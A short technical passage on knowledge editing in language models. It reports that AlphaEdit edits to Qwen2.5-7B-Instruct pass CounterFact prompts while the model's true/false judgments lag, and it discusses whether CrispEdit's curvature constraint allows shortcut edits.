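A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to judge whether the new statement is true. AlphaEdit's edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 86.0% of ordinary CounterFact prompts, but the edited model judged only 31.2% of the new statements correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model seems to complete the sentence with the new word but still rely on its old belief when judging truth, although it may just tend to answer "false".

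CrispEdit came out after this study, and Ikram and colleagues didn't test negations or true-or-false questions. Its edits act partly at later tokens, after the model has processed the word "not", so they could in principle affect the two prompts differently. But its constraint doesn't encourage this. A shortcut from "Danielle Darrieux" to "English" hardly changes the predictions on a sample of Wikipedia, so the curvature along it is low and CrispEdit permits it. To discourage the shortcut, an editor would have to include negated prompts about the edited subject in the training or protected text.
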